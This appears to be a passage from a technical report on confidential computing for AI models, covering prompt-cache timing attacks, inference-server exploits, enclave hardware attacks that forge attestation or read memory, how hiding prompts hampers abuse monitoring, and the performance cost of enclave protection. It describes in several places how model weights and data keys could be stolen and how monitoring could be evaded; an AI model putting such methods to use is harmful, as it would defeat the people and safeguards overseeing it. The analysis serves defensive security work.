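Some weaknesses come from features that save money, such as a shared cache. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a developer's standard instructions, and the first token arrives sooner when a request's opening is already in the cache. If customers share the cache, one can use the difference in speed to test guesses about another's prompt.

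Zhou and colleagues describe an attack called PromptPeek that reconstructs other users' prompts one token at a time. It exploits cache sharing and scheduling in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used inference servers. For example, if an attacker has guessed that a lawyer's prompt begins "Draft a merger agreement between", she can try different company names, keep the one that gets the fastest response, and then guess the next word. Some commercial services also had this weakness. An audit of 17 providers in late 2024 found prompt caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users.

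An enclave doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker only times the answers to her own requests. A separate cache for each customer would stop it, but the provider would lose much of the saving from sharing a cache. The SafeKV defence shares only the cached text that it classifies as harmless. It handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as separate caches and blocked more than 94% of the attacks on average, but its protection depends on recognising sensitive text correctly. Cohere says it gives each customer a separate deployment, which avoids sharing between companies but not necessarily between employees of the same company.

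Other bugs let an attacker run her own code on the server. In August 2025, the security company Wiz described a chain of three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. An oversized request caused an error message that included the name of a private area of memory. Triton lets users register shared memory by name to speed up transfers, and it didn't check whether the name belonged to one of its own private areas. An attacker could therefore register the private area, read and change its contents, and then take over the server. NVIDIA released a fix.

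Wiz's attack targeted the server software and didn't involve an enclave. If a provider ran a vulnerable version inside one, the attacker's code would run there too. It would have the inference server's privileges, so it could read the unencrypted prompts and weights, and the attestation report would still be valid.

The attacker still has to get the data out. A few stolen prompts could fit into an ordinary answer, but 140 GB of weights would take about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A strict cap on outgoing data, like the one RAND recommends, would therefore protect the weights much better than the prompts.

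The provider can also run the code that reads requests in a separate process with no access to the weights, or in its own enclave. A bug in that code would then expose less. The software that runs the model still handles both the prompts and the weights, so it has to be as small and well tested as possible.

### Hiding prompts also hides abuse

Providers look through conversations to find people who misuse their models, and they use what they find to improve their safeguards. An enclave that hides prompts from the provider also hides evidence of misuse, so it gives someone planning a cyberattack the same privacy as a hospital or a journalist.

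How much harder it is for a provider to detect abuse without reading prompts depends on the kind of abuse. Some important clues are outside the prompts. Anthropic reports that it linked the accounts in the distillation campaigns through shared payment methods, IP addresses, request metadata and synchronised timing. The front end of a confidential service still has access to most of this information unless the service also hides its users' identities.

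Other clues require reading the prompts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts are suspicious. A provider that sees only ciphertext can't tell that they are variations of the same prompt.

One solution is to run a classifier (a program that labels text as acceptable or not) inside the enclave, where it can read each conversation and block dangerous answers without showing the provider anything. This keeps most of the privacy, but as with screening private fine-tuning data inside an enclave, the provider can't review mistakes or see new attacks, and users may not be able to inspect the code.

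A classifier that examines only one conversation will also miss a campaign spread over thousands of accounts. To detect such a campaign, the enclave would have to store some information about past prompts from different users. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses stateless processing, meaning that it keeps no user data after answering a request. A service can't fully follow that rule and also compare today's prompts with last week's. The service could store only short fingerprints of prompts, but even these could reveal whether someone had sent a particular text.

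Alternatively, the classifier could send the provider a limited signal, such as a flag on an account. But serious abuse is rare, so most flags could be false. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and 100 of them are seriously abusive. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. On an ordinary service, staff could read the flagged conversations to find the 90. If they could see only the flags, they would have to ignore nearly all of them or suspend thousands of innocent users.

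The enclave could report an account to the provider only after flagging it several times. That should remove many false alarms, but it would miss someone who needs only one dangerous answer, and it requires the enclave to keep a count for each account. Alternatively, the enclave could release the text of flagged conversations to a small group of reviewers. Conversations would then stay confidential only if the classifier didn't flag them, and the service should disclose this to users.

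Even a single flag reveals something about a conversation. A government could order a provider to flag discussion of a banned political party instead of discussion of weapons. Attestation would help if users could inspect the classifier and their devices refused any version that wasn't in a public log, but not if the classifier were secret or loaded its list of topics after the measurement.

Rate limits and identity checks don't require access to prompts. They can make distillation slower and more expensive, because it needs a great many answers. But Anthropic's figures average only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic also says the networks replaced banned accounts with new ones. Stricter identity checks would make that harder, but the provider would then know exactly who is using a service that is supposed to be private. Rate limits do little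 against a user who needs only one forbidden answer.

The conflict is smaller for prompt injection because the user is usually the victim and has a reason to report it. An app could let users send suspicious conversations to the provider for investigation. But as the competition showed, an injected agent can hide what it has done, so many users wouldn't know they had anything to report.

The provider also has less need to read prompts when a company buys a deployment for its own staff. A bank, for example, can monitor its employees' prompts itself, and may already have a legal duty to do so. The provider still has to trust the bank not to train a competing model on the answers, but it can prohibit this in the contract and limit how many answers the bank receives.

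## How have enclaves themselves been broken?

An enclave protects a model only if the hardware works as its maker describes. Between September 2025 and November 2026, researchers published attacks on the enclaves that Intel and AMD build into their server processors. Some require a few minutes of physical access to the server's memory, and the chip makers have no fix for them. Others require only control of the host's software, and AMD has released or scheduled fixes for most of these. The attacks matter for GPUs too, because NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

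### Why encrypted memory can still leak

The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to the server's memory modules. But the encryption is deterministic, so the same value stored at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

If a program keeps the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, an observer sees one ciphertext for "yes" and another for "no". Once he works out which is which, perhaps by watching a case where he already knows the answer, he can read every later answer without the key. This works only for data with few possible values. Watching a model's weights this way would reveal little more than when they changed.

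The processor also can't distinguish old ciphertext from new. In a replay attack, an attacker records the ciphertext at an address and puts it back after the program has written a new value there. The processor then decrypts the old ciphertext without an error and gets the outdated value. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

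Chip makers accepted these weaknesses so that enclaves could be larger. To detect replays, a processor has to keep a protected record of the latest version of every block of memory, which grows with the memory. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel's earlier enclaves for PCs had stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server version supports 1 TB. A 140 GB model therefore needs the server version.

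Host software could once carry out replay attacks without touching the hardware, because the hypervisor decides which physical memory a virtual machine uses. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's enclave, explains that the hypervisor could restore old ciphertext, swap one page of memory for another, make two addresses lead to the same page, or overwrite a page with random bytes. AMD's first two versions of the enclave had no defence against this. SEV-SNP added the Reverse Map Table, which records who owns each page and which the hardware checks before allowing access. Researchers have since attacked this protection both by tampering with the wires between processor and memory, which gets around the table, and by trying to corrupt the table itself.

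### Attacks that need physical access

The physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker must also control the server's software. WireTap and Battering RAM, both from autumn 2025, work on DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel (2025) says both attacks apply to its third-generation Xeon processors.

WireTap only reads memory traffic, using the deterministic encryption to build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their contents. Battering RAM also tampers with memory access by making two addresses lead to the same location, so an attacker can copy another program's ciphertext and put it back later. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* notes that on AMD machines, an attacker could use this to replay another virtual machine's state and bypass the attestation measurements. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university where some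 of the Battering RAM team work, says the attack leaves no trace.

Chuang and colleagues then built a listening device for DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, but Chuang's team spent less than $1,000 on second-hand equipment and needed only tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The device could monitor just one of a server's 16 or more memory channels, so the researchers changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.

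Researchers stole a key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestation reports. When the processor creates a digital signature, it generates a secret one-time number and processes it in small chunks. Each chunk determines which entry the signing program fetches from a table. With 4-bit chunks, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit number takes 64 lookups. Encryption hides each entry's contents, but the ciphertext is recognisable, so the researchers could see which entry the program fetched each time and reconstruct the number. They could then calculate the signing key from that number and the finished signature. They needed to observe only one signature, on a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date.

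AMD's attestation key was safe from this attack because a separate processor does the signing, according to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*. But Chuang and colleagues did extract signing keys from ordinary software inside an AMD virtual machine. AMD's newest chips can stop the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but not someone who taps the wires. A software-only attack may also be able to obtain AMD's attestation keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the root secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC processors derive these keys.

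DDRop, published in September 2026, tampers with DDR5 memory without eavesdropping on it. Battering RAM's address trick is impractical on DDR5, which sends commands in a different format, so DDRop makes the memory drop a write instead. The interposer causes an error in the command and blocks the alert that would reach the processor, leaving the old ciphertext in place. The parts cost $159, and an attacker can install the board in minutes. The board runs at full memory speed, whereas The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier DDR5 devices had to slow the memory down.

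Dropping a single write can have large effects. Intel's TDX uses encrypted page tables to control which memory each virtual machine can reach. When trusted firmware sets up a new table, it fills the table with empty entries. If DDRop drops those writes, the table keeps data that the attacker placed there beforehand, and this data can give the attacker's own virtual machine access to any part of memory. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways:

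- **Reading a victim's memory.** They overwrote the settings of another virtual machine to switch on debug mode. They didn't have the key for those settings, so the new values were effectively random, and each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The hypervisor could then copy the machine's memory in readable form and restore the original settings.
- **Forging attestation.** They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its launch measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report with the false measurement.

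Intel offers a stronger memory protection mode for TDX. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, reports that Intel says this mode mitigates the flaw behind WireTap and Battering RAM. The mode only partly stops DDRop, because it prevents an attacker from tampering with other customers' virtual machines but not from forging the attestation of his own. That forgery may be enough for a model owner to lose the weights, because the key service would send the key to the attacker's machine.

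### How a stolen CPU key defeats the GPU check

Each NVIDIA GPU signs its attestation report with its own key. Chuang and colleagues passed the attestation check without stealing a key, even though their workload ran on an unprotected GPU.

The check fails because it depends on the CPU's report. The key service trusts the software in the virtual machine because a report signed by the CPU gives the software's measurement, and that software is supposed to make sure the GPU is in confidential mode. Someone with a stolen Intel key can run any program on an ordinary virtual machine and sign a report that gives the approved program's measurement.

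The attacker still needs a GPU report, and Chuang and colleagues found that they could present one from a different computer as their own. A fresh challenge doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other computer. The GPU's signature shows that a genuine GPU in confidential mode produced the report, but not that this GPU will do the work. Combining the CPU and GPU reports into one, as C8s does, wouldn't help if trust still starts with the CPU.

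After a successful check, the key service would encrypt the model's data key with a public key whose private half the attacker holds. He could then decrypt the weights and run the model on a GPU with confidential mode off, where he could copy them. The researchers demonstrated the false check on a tool for running code notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with Phala's dstack toolkit.

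The theft also affects customers who never used the compromised machine. Every Intel processor has its own key, but Keysight points out that a checker can't tell whether a report comes from a compromised key. If a key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker needs to break only one, which he can buy and take home.

### Attacks that need only the host's software

An intruder who takes over a cloud company's hypervisor remotely can't install an interposer, so the attacks in this group are a greater threat to customers who trust the company but worry about hackers.

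Three of these attacks exploit how AMD processors start up. During startup, a security processor on the chip fills in the Reverse Map Table. Its writes travel over the Infinity Fabric, a network inside the processor that connects the cores, memory and other devices. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the routes, and AMD's threat model already assumes that an attacker may have changed this firmware.

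In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed the routes so that the security processor's writes never reached the table. The chip still reported a successful startup. Because the table was not properly set up, the hypervisor could read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the attack worked every time and could switch on debug mode after the customer had checked the machine.

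Mior, an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, targets the same table through a separate flaw. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the team sent the security processor's writes to a graphics card. The team believes the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the expected values while the real table stayed partly empty. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on an EPYC 9135 processor. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own page, calls it a software-only attack, although it needs a device such as a graphics card, which AI servers usually contain several of.

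*BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), a third attack on the same network, tricks the security processor into writing values the attacker chose. XCA's site also lists an attack called Staleus.

StackWarp manipulates the stack pointer, which the processor uses to track its current position in the stack. The stack is an area of memory where a running program stores temporary values and the place to continue after finishing a subtask. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany found an undocumented setting that lets the hypervisor move this pointer inside a confidential virtual machine, if the attacker runs another program on the same processor core. The victim's program then reads the wrong value or continues in the wrong place.

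The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the flaw can be used to recover an encryption key from one faulty signature, get past password prompts and run code with full rights inside the virtual machine. The attack changes what the software does after launch, so the launch measurement stays correct. One of the CISPA researchers recommends turning off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core, for virtual machines with particularly high integrity needs.

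Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, reads data without changing it. The hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, which leaves part of its saved state in the processor's cache, and can then work out this data from the timing of instructions. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, but they had changed the virtual machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to step through the program until the key appears.

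| Attack | Access needed | Hardware affected | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Memory modules and host software | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Read, write, forge attestation on AMD | None planned by AMD; out of scope for Intel |
| WireTap (2025) | Memory modules and host software | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Read, forge attestation | Out of scope for Intel |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Memory modules and host software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Read, forge attestation on Intel | None planned by AMD; out of scope for Intel |
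| DDRop (2026) | Memory modules and host software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Read, write and forge attestation on TDX; more limited on AMD | No simple software fix |
| StackWarp (2026) | Hypervisor | AMD Zen 1 to Zen 5 | Take over running software, and so read and write | Microcode, July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked (2026) | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | AMD Zen 5; fixes also for Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Read, write, forge attestation | Firmware, November and December 2025 |
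| Mior (2026) | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a device such as a graphics card | AMD Zen 5; possibly Zen 3 and Zen 4 | Read, write, forge attestation | Security firmware, August 2026; full update due December |
| Skyfall (2026) | Hypervisor | AMD EPYC | Read | Microcode, August 2026; full update due November |

The fix dates are for AMD's main server processors. Fixes for its embedded chips generally come later.

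All the host-software attacks in the table are on AMD chips, but this doesn't show that Intel's are safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study the networks inside both companies' chips, but gave up on Intel's because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more documentation and open-source code, which makes flaws easier to find. Intel's TDX also has leaks that can be exploited with host software alone, and TDXRay used them to recover prompts.

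AMD's ratings may make some of these flaws seem less serious than they are for a model owner. It rated StackWarp medium severity, at 4.6 out of 10. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives Fabricked 5.9 and mentions only a possible loss of integrity, although the researchers could also read a victim's memory. These scores are lower because the attacker must already have high privileges on the host, but a customer who uses an enclave to keep out the operator has to assume that the attacker has them.

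A customer who rents a machine must rely on the operator to install the fixes, but can use attestation to check whether the operator has done so. AMD's bulletin on Fabricked lists the minimum security firmware version that an attestation report should show, and a key service can refuse keys to machines with older versions if its policy includes this rule. The rule doesn't stop an attacker who has extracted the chip's root secret, because they can probably sign reports for any version.

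### Side channels and faults on GPUs

Recent research on GPUs mostly concerns customers who share a server rather than a hostile operator. Two papers from 2026 show that one customer can learn something about another's language model by measuring delays. Neither experiment used confidential virtual machines.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows how one customer can spy on another when they use separate partitions of a GH200, an NVIDIA product that combines a CPU and a GPU. The chip counts how often the GPU uses each page of CPU memory, and a driver moves the busiest pages to the GPU. All the partitions share the counters and the driver, so a spy can time how long her own pages take to move and infer what the other customer is doing. The researchers could identify, with about 90% accuracy, which of several language models was running, and could estimate how many tokens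 it processed, with an average error of 4.6.

In the researchers' tests, customers ran containers that shared one driver on the host. In confidential GPU mode, the driver runs inside the customer's own virtual machine, so the driver part of the attack might not work the same way. NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider the leak a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and customers who distrust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink.

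Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, used one GPU to estimate the length of answers that another customer's model was writing on a separate GPU in the same server. Both GPUs reached the CPU's memory through the same controller, so the attacker's reads slowed while the model was writing, and the slowdown lasted longer for longer answers. Across five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean the estimates ranked the answers by length perfectly.

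The length could also reveal whether the model had refused to answer, because some models write much shorter refusals than answers. From a refusal, the spy could infer that someone had asked for something the model treats as forbidden. In the best case, this method identified refusals with a balanced accuracy of 95.5%, which is the average of the accuracy for refusals and the accuracy for normal answers.

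The attack works when the model constantly moves data between the GPU and the CPU's memory, for example because it doesn't fit on the GPU. But a more typical production setup, with short bursts of traffic, didn't leak enough to measure. The full attack also failed on about a third of new victim processes. Putting customers on separate memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

Song and colleagues ran the customers' programs as ordinary processes on a shared operating system. Encryption by itself wouldn't remove a delay caused by competition for the memory controller, and confidential mode also sends data through ordinary CPU memory. The leak could therefore also exist in confidential mode, but confirming that would need a separate test.

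A third kind of attack causes errors instead of measuring delays. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on two such attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. GeForge used errors in the memory of an RTX 3060, a graphics card for PCs, to gain full control of the host computer. The researchers said both attacks could do the same with an RTX 6000. The RTX 3060 is older than confidential GPU mode, so the test couldn't have used that mode. A confidential virtual machine is designed to withstand a compromised host. But most of the attacks on AMD chips require the operator's powers, and this attack would give those powers to an ordinary customer.

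### The dispute over physical access

AMD and Intel treat the interposer attacks as outside the protection they offer. AMD says it plans no mitigation for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel says TEE.fail doesn't change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Both companies gave the same answer on DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

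The companies can fairly say that they stated these limits in advance. AMD's bulletins refer to a table in its 2020 technical paper on SEV-SNP. A fix would also be difficult. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update. A fix therefore needs new hardware, which would have to detect replays without using too much memory or time.

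De Meulemeester and colleagues object that people buy confidential computing to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can walk up to the server. They note that a technician or contractor could install the interposer during a visit, someone could plant it during the server's delivery, or a government could demand access. After one short visit, the attacker can do everything else through software.

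Both sides describe the technology correctly, but the critics' argument matters more to a buyer who mainly worries about the cloud company. An enclave on current hardware with up-to-date firmware can keep out an intruder who has only remote access to the host. It makes spying harder for the cloud company but can't prevent it if the company is willing to send someone to the server.

Data-centre security measures such as locked racks, cameras and a rule that two people must be present make it harder for one technician to install an interposer. They do little if the company's management decides to install one or a government orders it to. A customer also can't confirm through attestation that these measures are in place.

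After TEE.fail, some services began to check where a machine is. Rezabek and colleagues propose one method, location evidence, which lets a customer refuse a machine in someone's home. Chuang and colleagues describe a stricter method, in which the customer accepts only specific processors known to be in secure buildings, so a key stolen from any other processor is useless.

Whether physical attacks are a serious concern depends on who owns the machine and whose secrets are on it.

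| Where the model runs | Who has physical access | Who is most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Servers rented from a large cloud company | The cloud company's staff, suppliers, a government with legal power over the company | The model owner and its users |
| The model owner's own servers | The owner's staff and suppliers | Users who don't trust the owner, and the owner if an employee is dishonest |
| A customer's building | The customer | The model owner |
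| An open network that anyone can join | Anyone who supplies a machine | Everyone who sends data to the network |

Model weights are particularly hard to protect on a machine in the customer's building, because the customer can work on it for months without the model's owner seeing. An allowlist of processors doesn't help when the processor under attack is on the list. On a rented server, the same attack would need the cloud company's cooperation or a dishonest employee.

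Networks that let operators join from any location, as long as their machines pass attestation, are also easy to attack. Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of several blockchain services that work this way. In one of them, all the machines shared a master key, so anyone who extracted one machine's private key could obtain the master key and expose the whole network's confidential data. An AI service that gives every server the same long-term key would have a similar weakness.

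### Consequences at each stage

Forged attestation is dangerous throughout a model's life because key services release secrets based on attestation. In pre-training, a false report could unlock checkpoints and private training data. In the hospital's case, both parties release their keys to what appears to be the approved program, so the attacker could get both the patient notes and the base model. At inference, the key service would release the finished weights, and a user's app would encrypt prompts for the attacker's machine.

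Forgery also undermines attested training records. A developer that makes such a record on its own servers has physical access to them and may have a reason to cheat. It could train on one dataset and sign a report with the hash of another. A record made on a rented machine is harder to forge, because the developer would need to break into the cloud company's building, get the company's help or obtain a key stolen from another processor that the checker accepts.

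Write access does the most lasting damage in pre-training. An operator could add poisoned documents after the software has checked the data, or change the weights directly. The software would then hash and encrypt the altered model as usual, and nothing in the training record would look wrong. The operator may not need to compromise every server, because in most large training runs the servers combine their gradients after each step, so false values from one server can affect the whole model. Olmo's 1,024 GPUs would fill 128 eight-GPU servers, and an operator could choose whichever was easiest to reach.

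During fine-tuning, someone with write access could skip the safety filter, replace examples or alter the adapter before the software encrypts it. The run may last only a minute, but an operator who controls the host can prepare the attack before it starts. At inference, the operator could switch off a classifier that blocks dangerous answers, or change the answers. Restarting the software from authenticated files would remove these changes, but the operator could repeat the attack.

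Read access most directly exposes the users of a deployed model. An operator who switches on debug mode can read prompts and answers from the CPU's memory for as long as the attack continues. The users' apps wouldn't detect this, even if they checked the enclave correctly when they connected.

The same access can also expose the weights, even if the attacker can read only a little memory. Copying 140 GB through a slow leak would take a very long time, but an operator who already has the encrypted files needs only the data key that decrypts them, which is typically 32 bytes long. Skyfall's recovery of a disk-encryption key shows why small leaks matter. Checkpoints and training data stored on the operator's disks are exposed in the same way. The software can reduce the risk by erasing the data key from memory as soon as it has decrypted the weights, although a training run needs a key again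 each time it saves a checkpoint.

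## What does enclave protection cost in training and in inference?

On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, enclave protection slows well-configured inference by about 1–3% and training on a single eight-GPU server by about 10–13%. Poorly configured inference software can lose more than a third of its speed. The benchmark behind these figures didn't cover training across many servers, which is how developers train their largest models.

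Asad and Grunseid ran the benchmark on one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each test twice on the same disks and GPUs, once with the confidential virtual machine and the GPU's confidential mode switched on and once with both off, so any difference in speed should come from the protection. Their company sells confidential computing and benefits if the measured slowdown is small. They assumed that the security guarantee holds and excluded startup and attestation time.

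### Two sources of delay

The GPU itself calculates at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delays arise when commands or data travel between chips.

The CPU controls the GPU by sending it many small commands, each starting one piece of the calculation. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command with the protection off and 15.7 with it on, because protected commands go through an encrypted channel. The extra 12 microseconds can add up, since a model may need nearly 200 commands for each step of writing an answer.

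Software can avoid most of this overhead by recording all the commands in a step as one graph, which the GPU then replays after a single command. The researchers tested this with a program that imitates a language model and sends 181 commands per step.

| How the program sends commands | Time per step, protection off | Time per step, protection on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 2.41 times |
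| As one graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 1.04 times |

Asad and Grunseid summarise the cost as

extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

The inference server vLLM splits each step into several graphs and still sends about 185 commands. For a real 9-billion-parameter model running on it, the formula predicts 2.2 milliseconds of extra time, and the measured figure was 2.28. The formula is less accurate for the researchers' own test program, where it also predicts 2.2 milliseconds but sending the commands one at a time added 3.7. The researchers call 12 microseconds per command a minimum, and they measured about 31 when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode together.

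The second source of delay is encrypting traffic between GPUs. According to a reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, performance won't degrade, because the hardware encrypts at or near the full speed of the link. Asad and Grunseid found that direct copies between GPUs were 11–18% slower, and that very small messages took about four times as long.

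The reported loss is 10% for the two group exchanges that models use most, but the accompanying measurements show larger losses. One exchange fell from 185 to 156 GB per second (16%) and the other from 149 to 130 (13%). Software can't remove this loss without giving up the encryption, but it can arrange the work so that the GPUs exchange less data.

### Inference

The figure of 1–3% comes mainly from MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters. With prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, it lost about 1.5% of its throughput (tokens generated per second) on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the speed of eight, so using all eight would double the hardware and roughly double the encryption loss for only about 6% more throughput.

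Enclave protection reduces performance more when answers are short. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048, although single measurements like these can be off by about two percentage points. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt and much less for each token they generate, so a long answer spreads the overhead from the prompt over more tokens. A service that processes long documents and replies with a sentence would lose more performance than one that writes reports.

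The way the software divides the model among GPUs also affects the loss. When GPUs shared the work of relating each token to earlier ones, the loss grew from 9.0% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts. In a test of another model, where GPUs did not share this work, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

The losses of 30–40% come from software that has not been adapted to confidential mode. After each step, the inference server copies the new token from the GPU to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the program has to wait for the copy, so the GPU sits idle. An 8-billion-parameter model on unmodified SGLang lost 34–39% of its throughput this way.

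Asad and Grunseid moved the copy to a separate worker thread, and the performance loss on a single GPU fell below 1% in most tests, with a worst case of 6.5%. These tests used a model with 72 billion parameters, which takes longer per step, so a fixed delay is less noticeable. But in another single-GPU test they report, the time per token fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching the speed without protection. Standard inference servers didn't yet include the change, so a customer should check for it before blaming the hardware.

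In the unmodified SGLang test, confidential mode used about 29% more energy per token. Power fell from 687 to 543 watts, while throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. The paper's conclusion that confidential mode doesn't increase energy use is therefore true only of the power a GPU draws at any moment.

### Comparison with other measurements

NVIDIA reports similar results from its own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model on newer B300 GPUs. With software that included the same kinds of fixes, throughput fell by 1.0–7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

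An independent test by Mozilla researchers found a larger slowdown on older hardware. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured two models on a single H100 rented from Google Cloud. Protection reduced throughput by 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17% for one with 30 billion. The paper reports these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the lower, protected speed. Its percentages show how much extra capacity an operator would need to make up the loss.

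The slowdown on a busy server can be worse than the average. The larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests with confidential mode on, compared with 40 with the mode off. At 32 requests, the typical wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity at first and then testing with real traffic. They didn't trace the causes of the delay, so it isn't clear how much of it better software could remove.

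*EnclaveX* found much larger losses on an H200, from 63% when the GPU handled one request at a time to 35% when it handled 64 together. The model had only 8 billion parameters and the prompts and answers were 128 tokens each, so the fixed delays made up a large share of each short step. By contrast, *Confidential LLM Inference*, the 2025 study of CPUs and GPUs, measured losses of 4–8% on an H100.

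That study also ran models entirely on Intel CPUs. On a single processor, a confidential virtual machine was 5.5–10.7% slower than the same hardware without virtualisation. Part of this slowdown comes from virtualisation itself, and the protection added 3–7%. Spreading the model over two processors raised the total slowdown to 12–24%, partly because the hardware encrypts traffic between them. As with GPUs, the slowdown grows when more data leaves the chip.

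| Study | Hardware | Model size (parameters) | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | Four or eight B200s | 229 billion | About 1.5% or 3% with long answers |
| Asad and Grunseid, unmodified software | One B200 | 8 billion | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | 397 billion | 1.0–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 and 30 billion | 15% and 17% |
| *EnclaveX* | One H200 | 8 billion | 35–63% |
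| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | 7 billion | 4–8% |

The studies used different models, software and traffic, so the table can't be used to rank the GPUs. The results suggest that a loss of a few per cent is realistic for a large model on well-adapted software, but an operator shouldn't assume a loss that small without testing.

### Training on one server

Enclave protection adds more overhead to training than to inference because the GPUs exchange large amounts of data in every training step. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on all eight GPUs. They used bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training, and also tried the more compact 8-bit format FP8. One model was a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token.

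| Model and format | Time per step, protection off | Time per step, protection on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, bf16 | 13.95 seconds | 15.8 seconds | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, FP8 | 14.5 seconds | 18.0 seconds | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 11% |

The researchers attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between GPUs. They say FP8 had the larger increase because faster calculation shortens each step, so traffic takes up a bigger share of it. But the FP8 steps in their test were longer than the bf16 ones, even without protection. The lost link speed can't explain all of the increase either. An 18% loss of speed makes a transfer take about 22% longer, so even a step made up only of transfers would grow by less than 24%. Slower small messages or extra commands may account for the rest. The FP8 result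 is therefore a reason to test before other training runs, but not a reliable estimate for them.

Suppose a training run takes 90 days without protection, and protection makes every step 13% longer. The run would take about 102 days. A developer that couldn't wait the extra 12 days would need roughly 13% more computing power, which would add $13 million to a $100 million computing bill. At the 24% measured for FP8, the run would take about 112 days. These percentages are for a single machine with eight GPUs, but a 90-day run of a frontier model would use many machines.

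An older study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger slowdown. Training on four GPUs became 8.68 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. NVIDIA hadn't released the drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers imitated the encryption with their own software running on the GPUs. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encryption, which is probably the main reason Asad and Grunseid measured such a small slowdown.

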